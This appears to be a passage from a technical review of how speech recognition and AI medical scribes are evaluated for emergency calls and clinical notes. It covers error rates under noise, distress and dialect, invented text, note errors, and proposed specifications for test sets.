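| Phone 1–2 metres away | 26.75% | 38.92% |
| Phone across the room | 32.08% | 44.44% |
| Phone outside the room | 45.32% | 53.44% |
| Acted fear | 34.06% | 45.35% |
| Acted sadness | 39.10% | 39.06% |

The overall error rate of 29.55% is a poor estimate for emergency calls. BERSt has only 14 phrases, all close to nonsense, such as "hungry action hippos fruit". Even with a calm speaker and a nearby phone, Whisper turbo got about 18% of the words wrong. By comparison, Harrington and colleagues put the best systems' error rates in standard tests at around 2% on read speech and 5–12% on spontaneous speech. Some of the "near the body" recordings also came from phones in pockets and bags.

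The differences between conditions are more informative. The same actors used the same phrases at each volume, so the 14-point rise for Whisper when they shouted comes mostly from the shouting. The rise for FastConformer was 21 points, which may be due to its size rather than its design, since it is a much smaller model than Whisper turbo. Even so, a service can't assume that a live product will handle shouting as well as Whisper does.

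Whisper had more trouble with sadness than with any other emotion, but FastConformer did not. The people who prepared the clips noticed that many actors sobbed when asked to sound sad. Callers cry often enough that an emergency service should test crying speech separately.

One advantage of nonsense phrases is that, as with street names, the surrounding words don't help the software predict the next one. A system that relies heavily on context may transcribe a shouted "he's not breathing" correctly and still get the shouted address wrong. BERSt can't show whether this happens, because it contains no addresses. It also has no telephone compression, conversation or interruptions, and the team removed clips in which the phone was too far away to pick up any speech.

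### Staged emergencies

Delgado, Walker and colleagues (2020) recorded more than 300 hours of unscripted speech from 115 people for *The SAFE-T Corpus*. Unlike actors reading a phrase, these speakers had to decide what to say as they solved problems together in a game designed to make them speak urgently and with effort over background noise. The paper describes how the team collected the speech. The US standards agency NIST used part of the collection for testing in 2019, in its OpenSAT series of evaluations.

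Recording people playing games is a good way to collect the half-sentences and changes of mind that scripts leave out. However, SAFE-T simulates first responders talking to each other, so it doesn't represent a member of the public who has never made an emergency call. Its players are under pressure, but they aren't afraid for somebody's life, as a caller may be.

In *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services*, Jin, Haroon and colleagues (2025) tested speech recognition for TeleEMS, a prototype for 911 video calls, on subject matter closer to that of a medical call. They wrote 40 conversations around pairs of symptoms from US ambulance records. Four volunteers read each conversation aloud into three microphones, which gave 480 recordings. The team ran 12 speech recognition models on the recordings, including versions of Whisper, Vosk and Google's service.

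Their main example shows that WER can be low even when the software gets every symptom wrong. Google's default service turned "shortness of breath" into "shown up of breath" and "ards" (acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition) into "arts", but transcribed the rest of the conversation correctly. Those are three word errors, two substitutions and one insertion, so the WER would be 5% if the conversation had 60 words.

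Jin and colleagues then trained a language model, EMSLlama, to find the symptoms in faulty transcripts and restore the standard terms. It produced exactly the right symptoms 89% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-4o. But they built its training examples from mistranscribed symptoms in 480 transcripts, which appear to come from the same recordings as the test. EMSLlama may therefore have learned the specific corrections the test required, such as "arts" to "ards", and could do much worse on new symptoms or speakers. A corrector like this can also turn a harmless phrase into a symptom that nobody mentioned. The test should include conversations without symptoms to measure how often that happens.

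The scripts also limit the result. Few bystanders would say "ards", and volunteers reading aloud don't hesitate or contradict themselves as real callers do. Adding everyday descriptions such as "he's gone blue" would make the test more realistic.

### Synthetic dialogues in noise

Moser and colleagues, at Bern University of Applied Sciences, tested six systems on German emergency dialogues. They wanted software that fills in ambulance crews' forms, so their test represents speech at the scene and in the ambulance, not telephone calls. Text-to-speech software read out 99 dialogues based on hospital records. The researchers mixed each one with four kinds of noise at five levels, from an SNR of 18 dB down to −2 dB, where the noise is stronger than the speech. The six systems produced 11,880 transcripts from the resulting 1,980 recordings.

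Besides WER, they calculated a medical word error rate (mWER), which covers errors involving diagnoses, procedures and drugs. The table gives the average differences in percentage points. Recapp, a commercial Swiss product, did best on both measures.

| Condition | Compared with | Change in WER | Change in mWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper v3 Turbo | recapp | +2.6 | +2.6 |
| Whisper v3 Medium | recapp | +3.9 | +4.0 |
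| Whisper v3 Large | recapp | +7.5 | +3.5 |
| Vosk | recapp | +15.6 | +8.3 |
| RescueSpeech | recapp | +51.8 | +34.4 |
| Background talking | Traffic | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Inside an ambulance | Traffic | +1.9 | +1.9 |
| Crowded indoor space | Traffic | +7.9 | +6.7 |
| SNR of 13 dB | 18 dB | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| SNR of 8 dB | 18 dB | +1.8 | +1.7 |
| SNR of 3 dB | 18 dB | +6.2 | +5.7 |
| SNR of −2 dB | 18 dB | +19.6 | +16.7 |

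Whisper Large had a higher WER than Whisper Medium but a slightly lower mWER, so the choice between them depends on the measure. In the crowded-space recordings, errors in medical terms included "intravenous" transcribed as "intranasal" and "oxygen mask" as "oxygen mass". A reader would probably notice "oxygen mass" but could miss "intranasal", because it is a real route for giving drugs.

The mWER leaves out much of what matters on a call because its word list has no everyday descriptions such as "collapsed", "no pulse" or "short of breath". Moser and colleagues left these out on purpose, since they weren't needed for the forms, and say a tool for live triage might need them. An emergency call centre would have to replace the list, because callers use such words to describe a cardiac arrest.

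The paper identifies 3 dB as a critical tipping point, but the noise levels tested are 5 dB apart, so the test can't locate the point precisely. Each figure for noise is also an average over six very different systems, and the threshold varies by product. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4o Transcribe's WER more than tripled between 10 and 5 dB. A service should find the limit for the product it plans to use.

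Background talking did surprisingly little harm, but the talking was indoor chatter from a crowd. A relative shouting answers beside the phone is a different problem, because the software may transcribe the relative's words as the caller's. Each kind of noise also seems to come from only one or a few library recordings, so the figure for crowded spaces may partly reflect the particular recording used.

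Moser and colleagues also compared the meaning of the transcripts using a semantic similarity score. At −2 dB the score fell by only 0.041 while the WER rose by almost 20 points. They take this as a sign that the core meaning survived, but more likely the score can't detect the damage. It fell by only 0.08 for RescueSpeech, whose WER was 52 points higher than recapp's, and a transcript with that many extra errors can't have kept nearly all of its meaning.

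RescueSpeech was by far the worst of the six systems, which shows that a product's name can be misleading. It is a version of Whisper tuned on about 1.6 hours of German rescue dialogues, and Moser and colleagues attribute its poor result to this small and uniform training set. Long recordings may also have contributed, since the test dialogues averaged about 1,670 words and software set up for short clips can lose most of a long recording. Recapp is also a version of Whisper, but its developers tuned it on thousands of hours of Swiss and standard German. Its accuracy on Swiss dialects was not tested, because the synthetic voices spoke standard German.

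The speech generator also leaves out hesitation, pain and panic. The researchers suggest that its unnatural rhythm could make some recordings harder to recognize than real speech, but that real distress and poor microphones would increase errors. Whisper had a much higher WER on real children than on synthetic child voices, so tests on synthetic speech probably underestimate errors overall. The Bern figures are therefore best used to compare systems and kinds of noise, not to forecast an ambulance service's error rates.

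### Accent and dialect under stress

*TRIDENT* (Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan, 2025) bases a design for Caribbean emergency services on the idea that fear may reduce speakers' control over which of two language varieties they use. Many Caribbean speakers move between standard English and a creole, and suppressing the more familiar variety takes effort. Acute stress reduces the capacity for that effort, so a caller who speaks standard English at work may report a flooded house in Patois. Speech recognition systems have had little training on Patois, so they would do worst when the caller most needs help.

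They therefore conclude that the system should move a call up the queue for a person to hear if the transcript is unreliable and the voice sounds distressed. Stress also raises the pitch and loudness of the voice, which software can measure without understanding any words. A language model separately checks for urgent content, so that a calm caller reporting trapped children doesn't end up at the back.

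The argument is plausible, but Galbraith and colleagues haven't tested it on Caribbean emergency calls, which they say they leave to future work. They cite measurements from other research that support separate steps of the argument. Madden and colleagues found that Whisper Large had a WER of 89% on Jamaican Patois, while the smaller Whisper Medium had a WER of 30% after tuning on Patois. Van Puyvelde and colleagues reported that average pitch rose from 123.9 to 200.1 Hz in recordings of real emergencies, including 911 calls and cockpit recordings. Neither result shows that callers shift towards Patois during a call, or that such a shift causes the errors.

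Madden and colleagues also fitted a formula for the WER on Patois, where M is the size of the model and D the amount of training speech:

WER = 158.06 × M^(−0.255) × D^(−0.269)

Doubling the training speech would cut the WER by about 17%, and doubling the model by about 16%. The difference is tiny, though Galbraith and colleagues cite the formula as evidence that more data helps more than a bigger model. Halving the WER through data alone would take about 13 times as much speech, if the formula holds that far. A service with many Patois speakers therefore can't expect a modest collection of recordings to solve the problem.

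The proposed confidence score has a weakness of its own. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

TRIDENT treats a sentence as unreliable if its score is below 0.7. If the model gives 19 tokens of a 20-token sentence a probability of 0.98 and the last, a house number, only 0.30, the sentence still scores 0.92 and passes. A poor phone line can also lower the score without any change of dialect.

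To test the main claim, researchers could compare a caller's speech at calmer and more frightened moments of one call. Linguists would mark how far the speech moves towards the creole, and testers would calculate the WER for each part. They would need to allow for noise and shouting, which may also increase when the caller is more frightened. The same design would work for regional dialects and for people who call in a second language.

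### A specification for an emergency-call test set

None of these studies combines real callers, a real telephone line and a count of dangerous errors, so a service has to build that test itself. The main test set should be a random sample of whole calls from the service's own archive. Confirmed cardiac arrests, child callers and whispered calls are rare, so testers should add a second set chosen to include more of them and report its results separately.

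| Feature | What to include | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Mobile, landline, internet and speakerphone calls | Error rates for each kind of line |
| Callers | Patients, relatives, passers-by, care staff, children and older people | Critical errors for each group |
| Languages | Common local languages and dialects, speech that mixes them, and calls with an interpreter | Critical errors for each language or dialect |
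| Distress | Calm, shouting, crying, whispering and breathless callers | Critical errors for each kind of voice |
| Overlapping talk | Interruptions, people in the background, and calls where the phone changes hands | Lost words, and words credited to the wrong person |
| Silence | Silent calls, open lines and long pauses, such as those during CPR | Invented text per hour without speech |
| Addresses and names | Unedited street names, house numbers, landmarks and spelled-out surnames | Calls where the transcript would send a crew to the wrong place |

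Tests should give the software audio in the same form as on a live call. If the phone system mixes the caller and call-taker into one channel, a test with separate channels will miss errors in telling them apart. Attribution matters because the caller may answer "no" to "Is he breathing?" while somebody in the background says "yes", and a transcript can get both words right but credit them to the wrong people.

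Two people should independently label the distress in each call. On CEMO, two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.61 for callers' emotions, so labels for what a listener can hear, such as "crying" or "shouting", will probably work better than judgements about what the caller feels. The random set should keep its natural share of calm calls.

House numbers need particular attention. *Digits micro-model for accurate and secure transactions* (2024) reports that Whisper turned "sixteen" into "sixty" and "three" into "spree", while Google's service often returned nothing for a single digit. The test should therefore include many similar-sounding and one-digit house numbers. Testers should score every mention of an address, because an address that is wrong in the live transcript for 20 seconds could mislead the call-taker even if the caller later corrects it.

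Some situations will be too rare to test even with a large archive of calls. Staff can act these out over real phone lines, using wording from past calls, and report the results separately from those for real callers.

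## What tests show about clinical dictation and consultations

Clinical speech is easier to test than emergency calls because hospitals keep dictations alongside the corrected notes, and actors can stage a believable consultation. But results for dictation don't carry over to consultations. In dictation, one trained speaker talks straight into a microphone and uses dense medical terms, while a consultation has two or more people who use mostly everyday words and may be some distance from the microphone. MedASR, a dictation model, had a WER of 42.8% on doctors' speech in mock consultations but makes far fewer errors on dictation.

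### Dictation before and after somebody checks it

The most detailed study of dictation errors is old, but it shows how much accuracy depends on the people who correct the text. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes that 144 doctors at two US health systems dictated in 2016. A professional transcriptionist corrected the software's text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it.

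| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|
| Software's output | 7.4 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the doctor | 0.3 | 7.8% |

An error counted as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone read the note and so affect the patient's care, even indirectly through billing or a lawsuit. This definition is broader than that of "critical" in the hazard list, but many of the examples would be critical too. The software wrote "no distal biliary obstruction" when the doctor had reported an obstruction, and it replaced Rapamune, a transplant drug, with verapamil, a heart drug. In one note, an order for oxycodone lost the abbreviation for "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored it.

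The transcriptionists did most of the correcting, cutting the number of significant errors from 468 to 41. The doctors then cut it to 21. Sixteen signed notes still contained the marks transcriptionists leave for words they can't make out, so some doctors can't have read their notes closely. The 0.3% figure doesn't apply where doctors dictate directly into the record, because no transcriptionist corrects those notes.

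The error rates for corrected notes are probably too low. The people who made the reference transcripts listened to the audio with the transcriptionist's version in front of them, so they may have repeated some of its mistakes. When two annotators checked the same sample of notes, each missed about 22% of the errors the other found, though most of the errors only one found were minor.

### Dictation software in 2026

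In *MedASR* (Wu, Variani and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers compare their model with two general-purpose ones. They trained MedASR on more than 4,500 hours of medical recordings, mainly doctors' dictation, and tested it on doctors whose voices were not in the training data and on EyeGaze, a public set of radiology dictation. The MedASR figures below are for the version with an added language model.

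| Dictation | Whisper Large V3 WER | Gemini 2.5 Pro WER | MedASR WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyeGaze | 12.5% | 5.9% | 5.2% |
| Radiology | 25.3% | 10.0% | 4.6% |
| Family medicine | 32.5% | 14.6% | 5.8% |
| General and internal medicine | 33.1% | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Internal medicine | 44.5% | 21.3% | 8.7% |

MedASR's lead over Gemini is large on Google's recordings but under one percentage point on EyeGaze. Google's test recordings come from the same collection as MedASR's training data, so they share its microphones, formats and transcription habits. MedASR's advantage is likely to be smaller at a hospital where these differ. Recording length may also affect accuracy, because Whisper can skip or repeat passages in long recordings, and one in ten of the internal medicine dictations lasts more than nine and a half minutes.

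MedASR's WERs can't be compared directly with the 7.4% from 2016, which seems only slightly worse. Zhou and colleagues counted a run of several wrong words as one error, so the 2016 software's WER would have been higher than 7.4%. The recordings also differ. Wu and colleagues give "hypo-" for "hyper-" as an example of a safety failure but don't report how many errors were clinically significant, which is a bigger gap in the evidence.

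MedASR was also tested in a live mode, in which text appears as the doctor speaks. Its WER barely changed on most of the test sets and rose by 0.3 points on EyeGaze. Live text helps with reading back, since the doctor can spot a wrong dose while still thinking about it.

### Several speakers and everyday words

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Automatic Speech Recognition Technology in Emergency Medicine Settings* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example of testing with several speakers instead of one. The study used 40 recordings, averaging about 11 minutes, of working ambulance crews treating a child mannequin in a mock ambulance, with four to eight speakers, a distraught parent and a single microphone. Services from Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft transcribed the recordings.

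The researchers marked everything in the human transcripts that belonged in one of 23 fields of an ambulance record, such as age, pulse or allergies. They then scored each field with F1, which combines precision (the share of the extracted words that are right) and recall (the share of the correct words that the software captured):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Google's service did best overall. It scored 0.912 on allergies, but all four services did poorly on the airway and the pupils, for which the paper reports F1 scores of 0.524 and 0.542. Those two scores come from only 14 and 11 mentions, and the perfect score for mental state means little because it comes from just one. Google's and OpenAI's services often wrote "mail" for "male", which a reader would understand but a program filling in a form might not process correctly.

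Google's service had the best field scores and the worst WER, partly because it wrote down sounds such as "uh-uh" more often than the others. The WERs can only be used to rank the services, because the paper gives them as numbers from 2.44 to 4.54 without a unit. As percentages they would be implausibly low for a noisy room with six people talking, and as fractions they would mean more than two errors for every word spoken.

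A second scoring method accepted any phrase with a similar enough meaning. It counted "diarrhea for the past few days" as correct when the speaker had said "two days", so it is unreliable for times or doses. The services tested date from April 2023, and current ones may do better.

Recordings of real patients are rarer. Hwang and colleagues used French psychiatric interviews, which lasted 49 minutes on average, with patients being assessed for their risk of psychosis. They checked whether Whisper did worse for some diagnostic groups. After normalisation, the average WER was 24% for patients at risk, 27% for the 11 not at risk and 27% for the 7 in a first episode of psychosis. The differences weren't statistically significant, but with two groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real one. The WER also included the psychiatrist's speech, which may have been easier to recognise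 than the patient's.

An average word error rate (WER) can hide higher error rates in the passages that matter most. Hwang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Miner and colleagues in which software had a WER of 25% on therapy sessions overall and 34% on passages about harm, such as self-harm or violence.

### The same consultations with and without noise

These tests stop at the transcript or at single facts in it. The noise test in *Beyond WER* (June 2026) goes on to the finished note, and it changes only the sound:

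1. The researchers took 272 staged consultations in English, about 52 hours in all, in the format of a medical school exam with an actor as the patient.
2. They made copies with added noise. Some had steady noise from an office, a cafeteria or traffic, and others had unrelated people talking. The SNR was 15, 10 or 5 dB.
3. Whisper Large V3 transcribed every version, with its random choices switched off.
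4. A Qwen3 language model turned each transcript into a structured note, with the same instructions and settings each time.
5. GPT-5.2 compared each note with a list of the facts in the consultation and graded it from 1 to 5. A grade of 1 or 2 made the note unsafe, meaning that it had at least one error that could plausibly increase risk.

With no added noise, the word error rate was 16.54% and 13.60% of the notes were unsafe. Steady noise at 15 dB raised the word error rate only to 17.25% but doubled the share of unsafe notes to 27.21%, and background speech worsened the results far more.

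| Added sound | Unsafe notes at 15 dB | Unsafe notes at 10 dB | Unsafe notes at 5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady noise | 27.21% | 25.74% | 40.44% |
| Background speech | 66.91% | 78.68% | 91.54% |

The paper's examples show how a few wrong words can change a patient's history. "Flights of stairs" became "steps", which turned a fairly fit patient into one who could hardly walk. In the noisy version, two hours of pain became two days. In another transcript, Whisper added a question about blood in the stool and the sentence "I take Metformin" to a conversation about a sore ankle.

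The number of unsafe notes doubled with noise, from 37 to 74. Chance differences between consultations are unlikely to explain the increase, even if none of the notes that were unsafe without noise were still unsafe with it. WER rose only slightly, but the noise could still have changed much of the text. WER is based on the total number of errors, and noise can make Whisper get some words right that it had previously got wrong, as well as the reverse, so two transcripts with nearly the same WER can differ in many places.

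Reversed negations don't seem to be the main cause of the extra unsafe notes at 15 dB. The number of conversations with at least one reversed negation rose only from 52 (19.12%) to 55 (20.22%). Some of the extra unsafe notes may have come from the language model, which can write a different note when harmless words in its input change. There were also slightly fewer unsafe notes at 10 dB than at 15 dB, which suggests that some of the variation has little to do with the amount of noise. A useful control would be to make harmless changes to the transcripts, such as adding or removing "um", and count how many notes become unsafe.

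Using GPT-5.2 as the judge is another weakness. GPT-5.2 also drafted the list of facts, which physicians then corrected, and the paper does not report how often clinicians agreed with its grades. Because the same judge graded every version, a consistently harsh or lenient standard would affect the increase less than it would affect the 13.60% or the 27.21%, so the increase is better evidence than either percentage.

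The use of staged consultations also limits the result. Exam scenarios contain many warning signs and allergies for the student to find, so a lost word is more likely to matter than in an ordinary appointment. Actors also speak in turn and keep to the point, which real patients often don't. The noise was added after recording, so nobody spoke up or moved closer to be heard over it.

Steady noise at 15 dB left the triage category (how urgently the patient needs care) unchanged in 93% of the consultations. A hospital that checked only for changes in triage category would have missed most of the damage. An evidence-checking step reduced the number of unsafe notes at 5 dB, but most notes were still unsafe when there was background speech.

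### Errors in the note that don't come from the transcript

Even a perfect transcript can lead to a bad note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. Of these consultations, 102 were mock or simulated ones from public collections, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Language models searched the 565 notes for possible errors. In two further reviews, models from different companies tried to refute each one, and a third model settled disagreements. At least one error was upheld in 177 notes (31.3%).

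Scribe A received the written transcripts, so none of its errors can come from speech recognition, yet 21.3% of its notes contained errors. Scribes B and C worked from the audio, and 40.4% and 42.3% of their notes contained errors. The products also have different language models and note formats, so speech recognition may not account for the whole difference of about 20 points. Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products. They compared the notes with the reference transcripts, not with the speech recognition output from B and C, so deciding where an error came from often requires judgement.

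| In the consultation | In the note | Scribe's input | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor suggests gastroenteritis | Advice, but no diagnosis | Transcript (A) | Summary |
| The doctor proposes a thumb splint, then changes it to a wrist brace | The thumb splint was applied | Transcript (A) | Summary |
| A telephone call, with no examination | An examination of the rash | Audio (C) | Summary |
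| Cetraben, a skin cream | Cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet | Audio (C) | Transcription, probably |
| Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day | Audio (B) | Either |
| An inaudible answer about allergies | An aspirin allergy | Audio (B) | Either |

The aspirin error is especially dangerous because the patient had chest pain, and a doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. It also shows why testers should keep inaudible passages in the test set. In another consultation, where the patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand.

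The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. Fox and colleagues re-tested a sample of 115 notes, changing only the instructions to one of the reviewing models. When they told it to refute an error whenever that was defensible, 27.8% of the notes were left with at least one error, compared with 96.5% when they told it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. A model from another company, given the strict instructions, flagged 54.8%. Interpreting a supplier's error rate therefore requires knowing the rules used to count errors.

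Two clinicians who checked samples of the errors upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12. They also accepted all 13 errors that the strict review had rejected and the researchers had mixed in. Either the review threw out many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever is flagged. The products had no patient records, which in a real clinic would often supply the name, sex and date. If invented identities and dates are excluded, the rate falls to 24.8%. Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells evaluation tools, so they gain if buyers worry about errors. However, they have published the evidence for all 618 findings, which represent about 265 separate errors because several searches often found the same one.

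### Scribes compared with clinicians

Fox and colleagues had no clinician-written notes for comparison, so their study can't show whether AI scribes make records worse. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study by Reddy and colleagues that made this comparison. According to Fox and colleagues' summary, 30 raters scored notes from 11 scribes and 18 people on five standard primary care cases, without knowing who or what had written them. The scribes scored lower on every aspect of quality. But the scoring scale was a version of one that performed poorly in a study of emergency department notes, where two ratings of the same note had almost no correlation.

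Doctors who use AI scribes are more positive about them. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of clinical notes created by ambient listening generative AI*, asked physicians to assess notes from their own clinics, and the physicians found no significant errors in 94.7% of 356 notes. They may have missed some errors, since a doctor who has forgotten a fact won't notice that it is missing from the note. In a larger set of 960 notes, physicians left 14.9% unedited, but they could have done so because the notes needed no changes or because they hadn't read them.

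In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a 2025 survey of UK general practitioners, 141 of the 1,003 respondents used an AI scribe. Of those users, 55% rated its notes better than standard ones, but 32% said errors happened often or always. These doctors had chosen to use the software, and the figures may leave out some who tried it and gave up.

### Reports from patients

Patients sometimes find errors clinicians have missed. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026) draws on 44 accounts from the public and a poll of 4,039 adults. One patient, who worked in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had it corrected. Another, with a communication disability, did not recognise the meaning the notes attributed to them. Someone else found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones.

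In August, The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reported another warning from the watchdog. One scribe had dropped "null" from "null demyelination", turning a normal finding about the nerves into an abnormal one. Another had replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one.

These reports show that errors reach real records, but not how often. People with a complaint are more likely to send in a report, while many others don't know that a scribe was used or never read their notes. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more errors than clinicians do. A service could get better evidence by asking a random sample of patients to check their notes soon after the appointment.

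### Invented text since the first Whisper study

The best-known evidence on invented text comes from interviews rather than consultations. In April and May 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings of 437 people, with and without aphasia, through Whisper twice. They looked for transcripts that changed between runs and had more words than the speaker had said, then checked them by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%, and judged 38% of the cases harmful. Some contained violence, invented illnesses or website addresses. This method would have missed invented text that was the same in both runs, so the true rate may have been higher.

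The finding mattered to hospitals because suppliers had built medical products on Whisper. Fortune (2024) carried a report that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using one from the company Nabla, although OpenAI advised against using Whisper where errors could seriously affect decisions. Nabla replied that it used Whisper only as a starting point and had trained its own model on 7,000 hours of medical audio. Nabla's reviewers found no invented text when they ran the 187 recordings through that model. But Whisper had failed on those recordings, and another model could fail on different ones. Even in a random sample of 187, finding none would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%.

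Research has produced partial fixes for Whisper. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports over 80% fewer hallucinations on recordings without speech, with no loss of accuracy on speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues adjusted the model's internal signals while it ran. In their tests on recordings without speech, this reduced the share in which Whisper Large V3 invented text from 86.88% to 27.33%. A hospital can't assume that its product includes either fix. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes Whisper as the system still running in practice, and points out that developers have trained other models on its output, which can pass on its faults.

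Newer systems can also invent text when no one is speaking. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of files that contained only noise, and Funasr-ASR did so for 29.3%. The researchers' own model, which they trained to recognise uncertain sound, did so for 4.5%. Because the test files contained no speech, these rates don't predict how often a consultation will contain invented text, but they do show that a clinical test needs to include silences, such as when a doctor is examining the patient or typing. Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective: Listening to Users when Auditing Medical AI Scribes*, call for audits that continue after a scribe is in use, much as regulators monitor drugs after approval.

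### A specification for a clinical test set

A hospital that uses both dictation and an ambient scribe needs a separate test set for each. As with emergency calls, each set needs a random sample and a separate group of rare but dangerous cases. The random sample should match the hospital's mix of specialties.

| Feature | Dictation | Consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Whole dictations, including the longest | Whole appointments in person, by phone and by video |
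| Speakers | Doctors and nurses with varied accents and speeds, including new staff | Patients, relatives, carers and interpreters, including people with speech or language disorders |
| Content | Similar drug names, doses, negations, left and right, and self-corrections | Everyday descriptions of symptoms, one-word answers, withdrawn plans and options the patient declined |
| Sound | The microphones and rooms that staff use | Steady noise, other people's voices, and patients far from the microphone |
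| Gaps | Pauses while the doctor looks something up | Examinations, typing, and inaudible names or answers |
| What to score | The text before and after the clinician's review | The transcript, the draft note and the signed note |

*Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) argues for testing with multilingual recordings of real consultations. A hospital whose patients switch between languages should test on full recordings of those conversations, including the parts in the second language.

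Testers should count speaker errors separately. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, treat words credited to the wrong person as a separate class from wrong, missing and added words. If the transcript credits a daughter's "I'm allergic to penicillin" to her mother, the mother's note may record an allergy she doesn't have. Testers who score medical terms should also record which version of the term list they used, as Behling does.

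To separate transcription errors from summary errors, testers should give the scribe's language model the reference transcript as well as the machine's transcript, and have clinicians grade both notes without knowing which is which:

effect of transcription = notes with a critical error from the machine's transcript − notes with a critical error from the reference transcript

To find out how many errors come from speech recognition, a hospital can produce notes from the recogniser's transcripts and from accurate transcripts of the same consultations, then compare the percentage of notes with errors. If that percentage is already high with accurate transcripts, better speech recognition won't make the notes safe. The supplier has to allow text input for this test, so the hospital should ask for it before signing a contract. Running each transcript several times shows how much the notes vary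 by chance.

Clinicians should also write notes for some of the same consultations, and the graders should apply the same written rules to those notes. To check the signed notes separately, testers can plant a known error, such as a reversed allergy, in some draft notes from staged consultations. They can then count how many of these errors the clinicians correct at their normal working speed.

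## Estimating the failure rate of a particular service

An ambulance service or hospital needs to know how often the software will make a critical error on its own calls or dictated notes. That rate depends on what kinds of speech the organization handles and how common each kind is, whereas a benchmark score measures performance on the benchmark's recordings. Researchers disagree about how well public test results can predict the rate for a particular service.

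### Whether an average over many tests predicts real performance

In *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue that the average WER across a large enough set of benchmarks "provides a good proxy for performance on real-world data". They trained the same model design on each of five public collections of English speech, and then on all five together. They tested each version on the public test sets and on Facebook's social media videos, which were sorted into clean, noisy and extreme sets. The table gives the average result across the three video sets.

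| Training speech | Average WER, public tests | Average WER, videos | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper text read aloud | 38.6% | 61.9% | 1.6 |
| Common Voice | 22.9% | 57.5% | 2.5 |
| Phone conversations | 15.4% | 31.9% | 2.1 |
| TED talks | 15.3% | 27.5% | 1.8 |
| LibriSpeech audiobooks | 12.7% | 30.4% | 2.4 |
| All five | 5.7% | 20.8% | 3.6 |

The public average puts the six models in nearly the right order, with only the TED and LibriSpeech models swapped, but it predicts their error rates poorly. WER on the videos was between 1.6 and 3.6 times the public average, and the best model had the highest ratio. That model's WER was 5.7% on the public tests, 13.5% on the clean videos and 29.6% on the extreme ones.

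The evidence for the ranking is also thin, because it comes from one private collection and half a dozen models of the same design. The choice of tests mattered greatly, as scores on TED talks alone accounted for 90% of the variation in the video results and scores on Common Voice for only 20%. Likhomanenko and colleagues say a firm conclusion would need a larger study.

Later tests give more reason for doubt. *ASR4REAL* (Riviere, Copet and Synnaeve, 2021), which shares an author with that paper, compared ten systems. Google's service had the highest WER of the ten on LibriSpeech but the lowest on Buckeye, a set of American conversations. But it was not the best on CORAAL, a set of conversations with African American speakers, where its WER for the median speaker was 58.1%, against 36.7% for a model built with Likhomanenko and colleagues' method. Tay and colleagues also found that rankings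 changed between languages and conditions. In *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), two large models with WERs of about 2–3% on LibriSpeech had WERs of about 38% on English with a Nepali accent.

Public test scores are a less certain guide to a service's failure rate when developers tune their models to those tests. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) found that the six models with the lowest WERs on VoxPopuli, from 5.4% to 5.8%, repeated between 18% and 30% of the mistakes in its reference transcripts. No model with a WER of 6.5% or more repeated over 10% of them. Averaging over more public tests doesn't help if developers have tuned to all of them.

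An average over varied tests is a reasonable way to rule out clearly weak products, but it can misrank close competitors and doesn't give the failure rate of any particular service.

### Weighting error rates by type of call

To estimate its own rate, a service can sort its calls into types and weight each type's error rate by how common the type is:

R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … = Σ wₖpₖ

Here wₖ is the share of calls of type k, and pₖ is the share of those calls with at least one critical error. Each call must belong to exactly one type, so the service needs a rule for calls that fit more than one, such as a crying child on a speakerphone. The figures in this example are invented.

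| Type of call | Share of calls | Critical-error rate | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm adult on a clear line | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Noisy line or unfamiliar accent | 15% | 4% | 0.6% |
| Shouting, crying or whispering | 5% | 12% | 0.6% |
| All calls | 100% | | 2.0% |

Giving the three types of call equal weight would give an estimated failure rate of 5.7%, almost three times the true rate, while testing only calm callers would give 1%, half the true rate. The third type makes up 5% of calls but 30% of failures, so improving recognition of those calls could matter more than a better score on ordinary ones.

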